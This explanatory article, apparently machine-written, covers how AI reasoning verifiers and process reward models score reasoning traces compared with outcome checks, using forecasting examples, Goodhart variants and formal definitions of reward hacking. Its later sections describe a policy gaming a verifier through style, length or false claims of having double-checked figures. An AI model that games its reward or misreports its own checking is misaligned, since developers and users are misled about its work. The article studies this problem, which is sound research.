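# AI verifiers that grade reasoning without checking outcomes

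## How reasoning is scored and how forecasts are scored

A large language model that solves a problem, draws up a plan or forecasts an event usually writes out some reasoning before it gives an answer. These written steps form a reasoning trace, which a grader can score separately from the answer. A reasoning verifier is a model that receives the question and the trace and scores the quality of the reasoning, without access to the true outcome. In an outcome check, a person or a program compares the final answer with the correct answer, or the forecast with the event itself. Researchers call the model that produces the answers the policy.

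Good reasoning and right answers usually go together, so a score for one can often stand in for a score for the other, but not always. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution in which a model correctly calculates that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but does so by claiming that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows the opposite case, in which the verifier accepted a faulty step that led to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the probability that two bags end up with the same contents after Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's and Bob moves a random ball back. The model counted five favourable exchanges but overlooked that Bob then holds two balls of the colour he received, so it answered 1/6 instead of 1/3.

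### Why anyone grades reasoning

Few grading methods work better than checking outcomes when the check is easy to run. A program can compare a number with a stored answer, or compile code and run tests on it. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit this kind of feedback with substantial progress in mathematics and coding, because it can score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading them.

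Many questions that people care about can't be checked so easily. A forecast of next year's harvest has no outcome until next year. Checking a research plan means carrying it out, which may take a laboratory months. A single sales figure reflects luck as well as judgement. Yang and colleagues give creative writing as one example of a task with many acceptable results and no stored answer.

Grading reasoning can also be useful when the outcome is known. A wrong answer at the end of a forty-step solution doesn't show which step was wrong, and a student reading the solution needs the steps to be right as well as the answer. Uesato and colleagues also argue for it on safety grounds. If developers reward an assistant for the satisfaction its users report over time, the assistant may learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Feedback on each action by itself would not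 reward this.

Process feedback requires someone who understands the task. An engineer can optimise the layout of a computer chip against measured power consumption and area, but giving feedback on each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. This is sensible, but it means using reasoning verifiers where people are least able to check whether the verifiers are any good.

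### Process reward models

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on school and competition mathematics in 2022 and 2023. A process reward model (PRM) is a model that developers train to score each step of a trace. The usual comparison was an outcome reward model, which developers train on whole solutions with a mark for whether the final answer was right. (An outcome reward model is still a reasoning verifier when it is in use. It learned from outcomes, but it has no answer key for the new solution in front of it.)

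Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with the right answer, however, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. Using a PRM instead of a majority vote to choose among the imitation-trained model's samples lowered the 11.4% to 3.5%. These step-error figures are noisy because human raters disagreed about what counted as an error. Even though it was trained on outcome labels, an outcome reward model matched human step labels more often (85% of the time) than outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a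 correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and collected far more labels. Their process reward model chose among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) then did without human labellers in *Math-Shepherd*.

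All of this work was in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and the researchers used those checks to show that their verifiers worked. A wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so grading steps and grading answers reward much the same thing. Uesato and colleagues warned at the time that this made the method look better in mathematics, and they expected the two kinds of grading to agree less in other subjects.

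### What a step score means

A PRM learns to predict its training labels, so the meaning of its score depends on where the labels came from.

Human labels are the most direct source. Lightman and colleagues' data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so knowledge of the outcome influenced the labels, even though the finished process reward model (PRM) isn't given the answer. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the probability that a careful reader with the same instructions would accept the step. Even careful readers disagree, and labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time to join the project.

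A reasoning step can be scored by sampling continuations from it instead of having a reader judge it. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step, had a second model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and counted how many of the finished versions reached the stored answer.

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the correct answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

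If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore estimates the chance that a particular completer will succeed from this step, while one trained on hard labels estimates whether that completer can still succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this is different from estimating whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label because a strong completer fixes the error, and a weak completer can fail after a correct step. The method also needs a stored answer to check continuations against, so it can't be used on a forecast whose event hasn't happened yet.

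Developers can also have another model label the steps. The PRM's score then estimates that model's verdict, even where the verdict is wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B to label steps for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. The researchers also labelled 50 reasoning traces by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 84% of steps. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small.

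Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs on all three kinds of label. They measured how often a PRM's top choice among eight solutions had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. They also measured how well the PRM located the first wrong step in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones.

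| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer, best of 8 (%) | Locating the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Another model's verdicts | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human readers | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on continuation labels was the best of the three at picking answers and the worst at finding errors, while the one trained on human labels did the opposite with less than a third of the data. The three differed by only one point at picking answers, and all scored below the 66.2 achieved by a plain majority vote among the eight solutions. They differed much more at finding errors. The team then kept only the samples where the continuation labels and the labelling model placed the error at the same step. A PRM trained on these samples, about 40% of the data, found errors about as well as one trained on the full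 set of model verdicts.

A newer approach uses a mechanical checker to produce labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels for proofs written in ordinary language on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. No comparable program exists for checking sales forecasts.

### From step scores to one score

Whatever its labels, a PRM scores a step from the question and everything written up to and including that step:

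rᵢ = PRM(question, steps up to i)

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. For example, if a four-step solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, the last score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.4 and the product is about 0.31. Using the last score ignores the low score on the third step, while using the minimum makes it the score for the whole solution.

Whether to combine step scores by taking their product or their minimum depends on what the labels mean. If each rᵢ is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues define their solution score that way. The product penalises length: ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, while three steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.73, even though each of the ten scored higher. The minimum removes that penalty but uses only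 the lowest step score. The choice made little difference in their experiment, where 78.2% of problems were solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

When a PRM is trained on continuation labels, its score at the last step already estimates the chance that the whole solution ends in the right answer. Multiplying that score by earlier estimates of the same chance counts the same doubt several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs with continuation labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs with labels from people or a judging model. *Math-Shepherd*, which made continuation labels popular, used the minimum, however. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, follow the same logic with two open PRMs, using the last score for Skywork's, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen's, which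 is meant to identify the first error.

A process score can unintentionally become an answer score. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the open PRMs they examined gave their lowest step score to the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A grader who takes the minimum step score from such a model is often using its score for the answer.

### Judges, rubrics and written critiques

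An LLM judge is a large language model instructed, and sometimes further trained, to grade responses. It needs no step labels. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the judge usually either scores one response, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. In some set-ups the judge also receives a reference answer, which makes it a flexible kind of outcome check, so it no longer fits the definition of a reasoning verifier.

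*$V_1$* (2026) includes a typical instruction for a judge. The judge acts as a math contest grader, lists the checks it performed, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 means certainly correct and 5 means uncertain. It may not give credit for method and uses the reasoning only as evidence of whether to trust the final answer. Under other instructions, the judge grades the quality of the reasoning itself, so a reader who sees a "judge score" in a paper has to check which of the two it measures.

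A rubric breaks the grade into parts. In one method that Wolfe describes, a model drafts between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from an expert's reference answer, and attaches a weight w to each. The judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion (c = 1) or fails it (c = 0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

Alternatively, the judge sees all the criteria at once and gives a single overall mark. Rubrics make the standard visible, so anyone can dispute it. They also determine what counts toward the score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading score even when the written feedback reads well.

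Wolfe lists the known biases of LLM judges. They tend to favour longer responses and responses they wrote themselves, the order of presentation can sway them, and they do badly at grading problems they could not solve. This last weakness is unavoidable in forecasting, because a judge cannot look up the outcome in advance.

Liu and colleagues distinguish generative verifiers, which write a critique before they score, from discriminative verifiers, which return only a number. A generative verifier's score comes either from the text it writes or from the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" at the end. In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, generative verifiers typically did better than discriminative ones built on the same base model, but they took more time and compute. Generative verifiers overlap with judges and process reward models, since a judge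 that explains itself before giving a mark is also a generative verifier, and some process reward models now write a critique of each step.

A critique can itself be wrong, for example when it identifies a flaw that does not exist. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that both writes and checks proofs, addresses this with a further check on the critique, which its developers call meta-verification. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that this check greatly reduced the number of invented flaws, and the model went on to achieve gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

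By 2026, the 2023 form of the PRM was one of several options. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes answer checks and test runs for mathematics and code, rubrics and LLM judges for open-ended work, and generative verifiers for both. Models now write many of the rubrics and, in some systems, revise them during training. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes learned verifiers as an integral part of recent systems that have solved open research problems in mathematics.

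### Scoring a forecast against the event

Forecasts have their own outcome checks, and these are much older than language models. For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

b = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. To give a sense of the scale, the authors put superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, at 0.086 on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The best AI systems stood at 0.103 when they wrote, with a preview of the model Grok 4.20 among them.

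The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability p, a forecast f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster reports p and positive otherwise. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it.

Because chance affects the score, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who knows the probability and says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, and so does better on 30% of such questions. The informed forecaster comes out ahead over hundreds of questions, but with only one or two outcomes, it is reasonable to want to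 examine the reasoning.

For quantities such as sales or electricity demand, one common measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive method on past data:

MASE = [ (1/h) Σ |yₜ − fₜ| ] / [ (1/(n − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

The upper sum runs over the h periods of the forecast, with y for the actual value and f for the forecast. The lower sum runs over the past data, from period m + 1 to period n, where the naive method predicts that each value will equal the one m periods earlier. With daily data and m = 7, it repeats the previous week's values. Forecasters conventionally take a score below 1 to mean that the forecast beat the naive method.

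### A heatwave, with invented numbers

A reasoning score and an outcome check can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Two plans forecast a town's electricity demand for the coming week. Demand was 100 units every day last week. The naive method, which repeats the previous week, has missed by an average of 10 units a day in the past.

The detailed plan is a page long. It covers the effects of a coming heatwave on air conditioning, shop refrigeration and office hours, and forecasts that demand will rise by 18 units to 118. The other plan is a single line, which repeats last week's figure of 100 as its forecast. The heatwave arrives, and demand is 106 units every day.

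A judge grades both plans before the week begins, using a rubric for detail and consistency. Each plan earns 3 points for naming the factors at work, 3 for estimating the size of their effects, and 4 if the forecast follows from the plan's reasoning. The last item is called a consistency score.

| | Detailed plan | One-line plan |
|---|---|---|
| Names the factors (3) | 3 | 0 |
| Estimates their effects (3) | 3 | 0 |
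| Forecast follows from the plan (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Forecast | 118 | 100 |
| Error against 106 | 12 | 6 |
| MASE | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The judge gives the detailed plan full marks and the one-line plan less than half, but the detailed forecast misses by twice as much as the one-line forecast. The judge applied the rubric correctly, because the detailed plan names real factors, gets the direction of the effect right and sticks to its own conclusion. The forecast is wrong because the plan uses a figure of 18 that should have been 6, and nothing in the plan reveals the error. The judge could object only if it already knew how strongly this town's demand responds to heat. Checking the forecast for consistency with the plan doesn't help, because a forecast that follows from a wrong estimate carries the same error.

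The one-line plan doesn't deserve much credit either. It is the naive method, and it scores 0.6 only because this week resembled the last one more closely than weeks usually do. MASE compares a forecast's error with the naive method's average past error, so almost any cautious forecast scores well in a quiet week. This case is also invented, so it shows only that such a disagreement is possible. Finding out how often it happens with real models requires measurement.

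### What people do with the score

A reasoning score can be included in a report, used to choose between answers, or used to train a model, and a flaw in the verifier has different consequences in each case.

When the score is used for reporting, it appears next to an answer or in a table of results, and a person decides how to interpret it. The score doesn't change the policy. If the judge overrates long plans, readers will overrate them too, but they can still correct this once the outcomes are known.

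Selection uses scores to choose which output to show. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which the policy produces N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues also tried a weighted vote, which adds the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the largest total. A score can also determine which examples enter a training set, or whether the system answers. Uesato and colleagues had their system withhold its answer on the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, and the error rate on the remainder fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

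In training, the score becomes the reward, and the model learns to increase it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, an instance of Goodhart's law. The evidence that Liu and colleagues survey suggests that a verifier that works well for one use may not work well for another. Process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting among multi-step solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where using them can lead to severe reward hacking.

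The heatwave plans show how directly a reward acts. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the policy produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the group contains only the two plans, with reasoning scores of 1.0 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The detailed plan gets an advantage of +1 and the one-line plan gets −1, so the update makes plans like the detailed one more likely. A reward based on the forecast error would reverse both signs.

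## Theory: why a good reasoning score need not mean a good forecast

### Missing information

The detailed heatwave plan's only error was to estimate the effect of the heat at 18 units when the true effect was 6. If two towns with the same past demand received this same plan, and demand then rose by 6 units in one and by 18 in the other, the verifier would score both plans the same because the question and trace are identical. Yet one forecast would be exactly right and the other would be off by 12 units. A better verifier would have the same problem, because it could determine at most that towns like these respond by 6 units about as often as by 18.

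The argument has a general form. Let q be the probability that a forecast proves right, given the question and the trace. Let o be what happens (1 if the forecast is right, 0 if it is wrong) and s the verifier's score. The expected squared error of the score is

E[(s − o)²] = E[(s − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

This is the earlier split of the Brier score, applied to the verifier instead of the forecaster. The second term now depends only on how uncertain the outcome remains given the question and the trace, so no verifier can reduce it.

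Knowledge from its training or a web search can improve a verifier's estimate. The verifier may detect that a trace misquotes last year's figures or leaves out how rarely such events happen. But everything it can look up dates from before the event.

In mathematics, unlike forecasting, the question already determines the answer. A reader with unlimited time could set q to 0 or 1 for any solution, and the second term would vanish. A verifier in mathematics lacks only working time or skill, and developers can supply more of both. They can't supply a forecast's missing information, such as next week's electricity demand, so a verifier's success on competition problems is little evidence of how well it could do on forecasts.

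The limit also means that even a perfect verifier's scores can correlate weakly with single outcomes. Suppose the correct q is 0.6 for half of all traces and 0.8 for the other half, and a perfect verifier scores every trace correctly. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the outcomes one of about 0.46, and the correlation between them is the ratio of the two, about 0.22. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is bad, though real verifiers may be well below this ceiling.

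### Detail and plausibility

One way to fall below the ceiling is to be impressed by detail. Each added condition leaves fewer ways for a scenario to come true, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and showed how readily people break it. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller.

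Professional forecasters also gave a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to one of its parts. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

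A causal link between two events seems to be a large part of why people judge both together to be more probable than one alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead gave the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Reasoning traces are full of such causal links. A plan that explains why each event will happen reads better than a bare list of events, and a judge may count that as evidence that the events will happen.

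Psychologists have disputed these experiments for decades. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people who choose the feminist bank teller often aren't judging mathematical probability. In everyday language "probable" can also mean plausible or credible, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were only about set membership. They asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements about Linda and then paraphrase the word "probability". Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that wording matters. In another version of the health survey, asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage" reduced errors from 65% to 25%.

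Misunderstanding can't explain everything, though. Tversky and Kahneman also let students bet on sequences of dice rolls, without using the word "probability", and 65% of those playing for real money picked a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won. Kahneman and Hertwig later designed joint experiments with Mellers as arbiter, and found that asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Clearer phrasing removed it, but only when participants judged the item without others to compare it with.

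*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. Some participants estimated that about 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while others estimated that about 19 were feminist bank tellers. Clearer phrasing made no difference. The effect did not appear with a second character, James. The bias is real, but it depends heavily on the story, and the famous 85% does not indicate its usual size.

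The Istanbul result can also be read more charitably. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland were shown a way relations could break down that the other group may not have considered. On this reading, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the group that saw only the suspension gave too low a figure. Detail can help a verifier in the same way, by supplying a cause it would have missed.

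AI models can make this error too. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), researchers gave Jev, an AI decision model, a conjunction problem 500 times in its original form and 500 times in an edited form. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, similarly answered an altered Linda problem with the solution to the original. Both models were shown both statements, but a judge that scores one plan at a time, like the forecasters in Istanbul, has no simpler plan to compare it with.

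The conjunction rule applies only to details that must all come true for a forecast to be right, such as the steps of a plan. A forecast that relations will break down can be right even if the reasons given for it are wrong, and a historical base rate in the trace adds evidence without adding a condition. A verifier therefore has to distinguish details that a forecast depends on from details that support it, but a rubric item such as "gives specific detail" rewards both.

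### Five steps at 0.8

The same problem can arise in arithmetic, with no judgement of plausibility involved. Take a plan with five independent steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success, where every step has to work. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A plan can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is likely to work. Inferring "probably A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B" is therefore invalid, as philosophers have known for decades under the name "conjunctivitis". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests language models on this inference.

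The minimum ignores the number of steps, and so do averages. *TrajSelector* (2025) picks the best of N solutions by the arithmetic mean of their step scores, and *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which is the product with the effect of length taken out. Here is how such rules treat the five-step plan and a shorter plan with two independent steps at 0.75:

| Rule | Five steps at 0.8 | Two steps at 0.75 |
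|---|---|---|
| Product (the true chance of success) | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.75 |

All the rules except the product give a higher score to the plan that is more likely to fail. Padding a plan with trivial steps makes the arithmetic mean even more misleading. A plan with one step at 0.5 has a mean of 0.5. Adding nine such steps at 0.99 raises the mean to 0.94 but slightly lowers the chance of success, to 0.46.

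The product is exact if each 0.8 is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. If each 0.8 is a separate estimate, the plan's chance of success depends on how often the steps fail together. It is highest, at 80%, when all five steps succeed or fail together, so the minimum is correct only in this most optimistic case. It falls to zero when no two steps ever fail together, because the five 20% chances of failure then add up to 100%.

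This problem hardly shows up in mathematics tests. The product and the minimum did almost equally well in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise found only small differences between the product and the last score. Perhaps this is because the candidates are all attempts at the same problem and tend to have similar numbers of steps. Plans for a business or a laboratory can differ much more in length.

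### Picking the best of many

Even a score with no bias towards detail or length can mislead when a system uses it to choose among many answers. Suppose that the score S and the true quality Q of the answers are both standard normal variables, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ = 0.2. If they are jointly normal, quality splits into a part that follows the score and a part that has nothing to do with it:

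Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × E

Here E is another standard normal variable, independent of S. Choosing the answer with the highest score tells us nothing about E, so its expected value stays at 0. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore ρ times its expected score:

expected quality of the best of N = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables:

m(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

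In the integral, φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. Any of the N scores may be the highest, at some value x, and the other N − 1 must then be below x. Working out the integral gives m(10) ≈ 1.54 and m(100) ≈ 2.51, which leads to these results:

| Number of answers | Score of the chosen answer | Its expected quality | Chance that it is worse than average |
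|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 25% |

The highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected quality is only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Almost a third of answers chosen this way are worse than an average answer. A perfect verifier choosing the better of two answers would do slightly better, with an expected quality 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

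Selecting answers by an inexact measure of quality also tends to select for errors in the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In their simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. The answers that score highest then tend to have both high quality and lucky noise, so their scores overstate how good they are. In this model, a correlation of 0.2 between score and quality means the noise has 24 times the variance of the quality.

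*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat with Bayes' theorem. In the example, that means multiplying every score by 0.2. The correction gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's quality, but it doesn't improve the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. It also requires knowing that the correlation is 0.2, which takes a set of outcomes to measure.

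Selecting answers by a weak score still improves quality on average in this model, and the gain grows with N. The gain is less useful when the answers differ little. If all 100 plans come from one policy and are based on a heat effect of 18, a gain of half a standard deviation in quality may be almost no improvement.

The result also depends on the normal distribution, in which enormous errors are very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure to extremes depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are more common. For example, a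 verifier might score most traces sensibly but give the highest score to one bad trace in 500. Such a trace will rarely appear among 10 candidates, but at least one will probably appear among 1,000 and be selected.

### Changing the answers to suit the score

Unlike selection, training changes which answers the policy produces. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and style, where style means anything that raises the score without improving the forecast, such as tidy headings or a confident tone. A policy can then raise its score through style alone, and it receives the same reward as if quality had improved by that amount.

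The GRPO formula makes this worse when the answers agree. Two traces might both forecast 118 units but receive rewards of 0.80 and 0.82 because one has a neater layout. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for the one-line plan and the detailed plan, whose rewards were 0.4 and 1.0. When answers differ only in style, the update therefore reinforces only style, and does so as strongly as if the rewards were far apart.

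Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal, all of which can affect a reasoning verifier. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal doesn't hold. A developer might check a verifier on plans of up to a page, where longer plans really are more careful, and then train a policy until it writes ten pages. The verifier may have learned a rule that is roughly right only for short plans, or long plans may differ in kind from short ones. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate than the effect of noise, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

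Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure, directly or through something else, in a way that doesn't advance the goal it was correlated with. Among human forecasters, careful people may write longer explanations and also forecast better. Length then predicts accuracy, but telling a model to write more doesn't make it more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model learns to favour length, and choosing answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

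Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story, possibly a legend, in which officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Training on a verifier's score is similar because the developer rewards the score and the policy may learn to write any text that raises it. For example, a policy can claim to have double-checked its figures without doing so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the score, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

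### A formal definition of reward hacking

These mechanisms explain how a score and a goal can separate. A more basic question is when they are certain not to. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) its average reward under the proxy, which is the score used in place of the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

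J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders. If the heatwave result held on average over many weeks, a policy that writes detailed plans and one that writes one-line plans would be such a pair.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. A clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Leaving things out of a score can be harmless or harmful, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

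Their main theorem is that if policies may randomize their actions in any way, no proxy is safe in this sense unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A simplified version of the argument starts by assuming that the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. One policy is then best by both rewards, and another is worst by both. Choosing between these two at random, with the best one's share running from 0 to 1, gives a range of mixtures. Any other policy scores the same as some mixture on the true reward and the same as some mixture on the proxy. Suppose those mixtures have shares of 0.4 on the true reward and 0.6 on the proxy. The mixture with a share of 0.5 then scores higher than the policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The two shares must therefore be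 equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

The result is less severe for a finite set of policies. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Choosing from a fixed list of 100 answers is a finite problem of this kind, while training a model that samples its words is much closer to the severe case. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that any particular verifier is one.

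The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find that pair, so a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts a result as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

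An invented example shows what this version leaves out. A policy has 10 units of effort, and each unit adds either 1 point of quality or 3 points of style to its score. The base policy splits its effort evenly, so it has 5 points of quality and a score of 20. The highest score is 30, which takes putting all the effort into style and leaves no quality. That is reward hacking by the later definition. If style took no effort, the policy could keep its 5 points of quality while its score rose without limit. Quality wouldn't fall, so this wouldn't count as hacking, but the score would no longer be informative.

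### Bad luck and bad reasoning

Single outcomes are still a poor way to judge reasoning. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will look wrong on about three in ten of them. Concluding from one of those misses that the reasoning was bad is an error psychologists call outcome bias. Poor reasoning can also lead to a good outcome by luck.

This noise is an argument for grading reasoning. In the earlier example, one forecaster rightly says 70% and another always says 50%. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average gap between their Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. A company that makes four big decisions a year would need about two decades to collect that much evidence. A competent reader of their reasoning might see within minutes that the second forecaster has done no work.

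Averaging outcomes over many forecasts makes them far more informative. In the earlier example of a perfect verifier, where half the traces deserved 0.6 and half 0.8, the correlation with a single outcome was 0.22. If each forecaster produces only one kind of trace, the correlation with the share of 20 independent forecasts that proved right is 0.71. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found a similar pattern in a real tournament, where scores for explanations correlated at 0.19 with accuracy on single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season.

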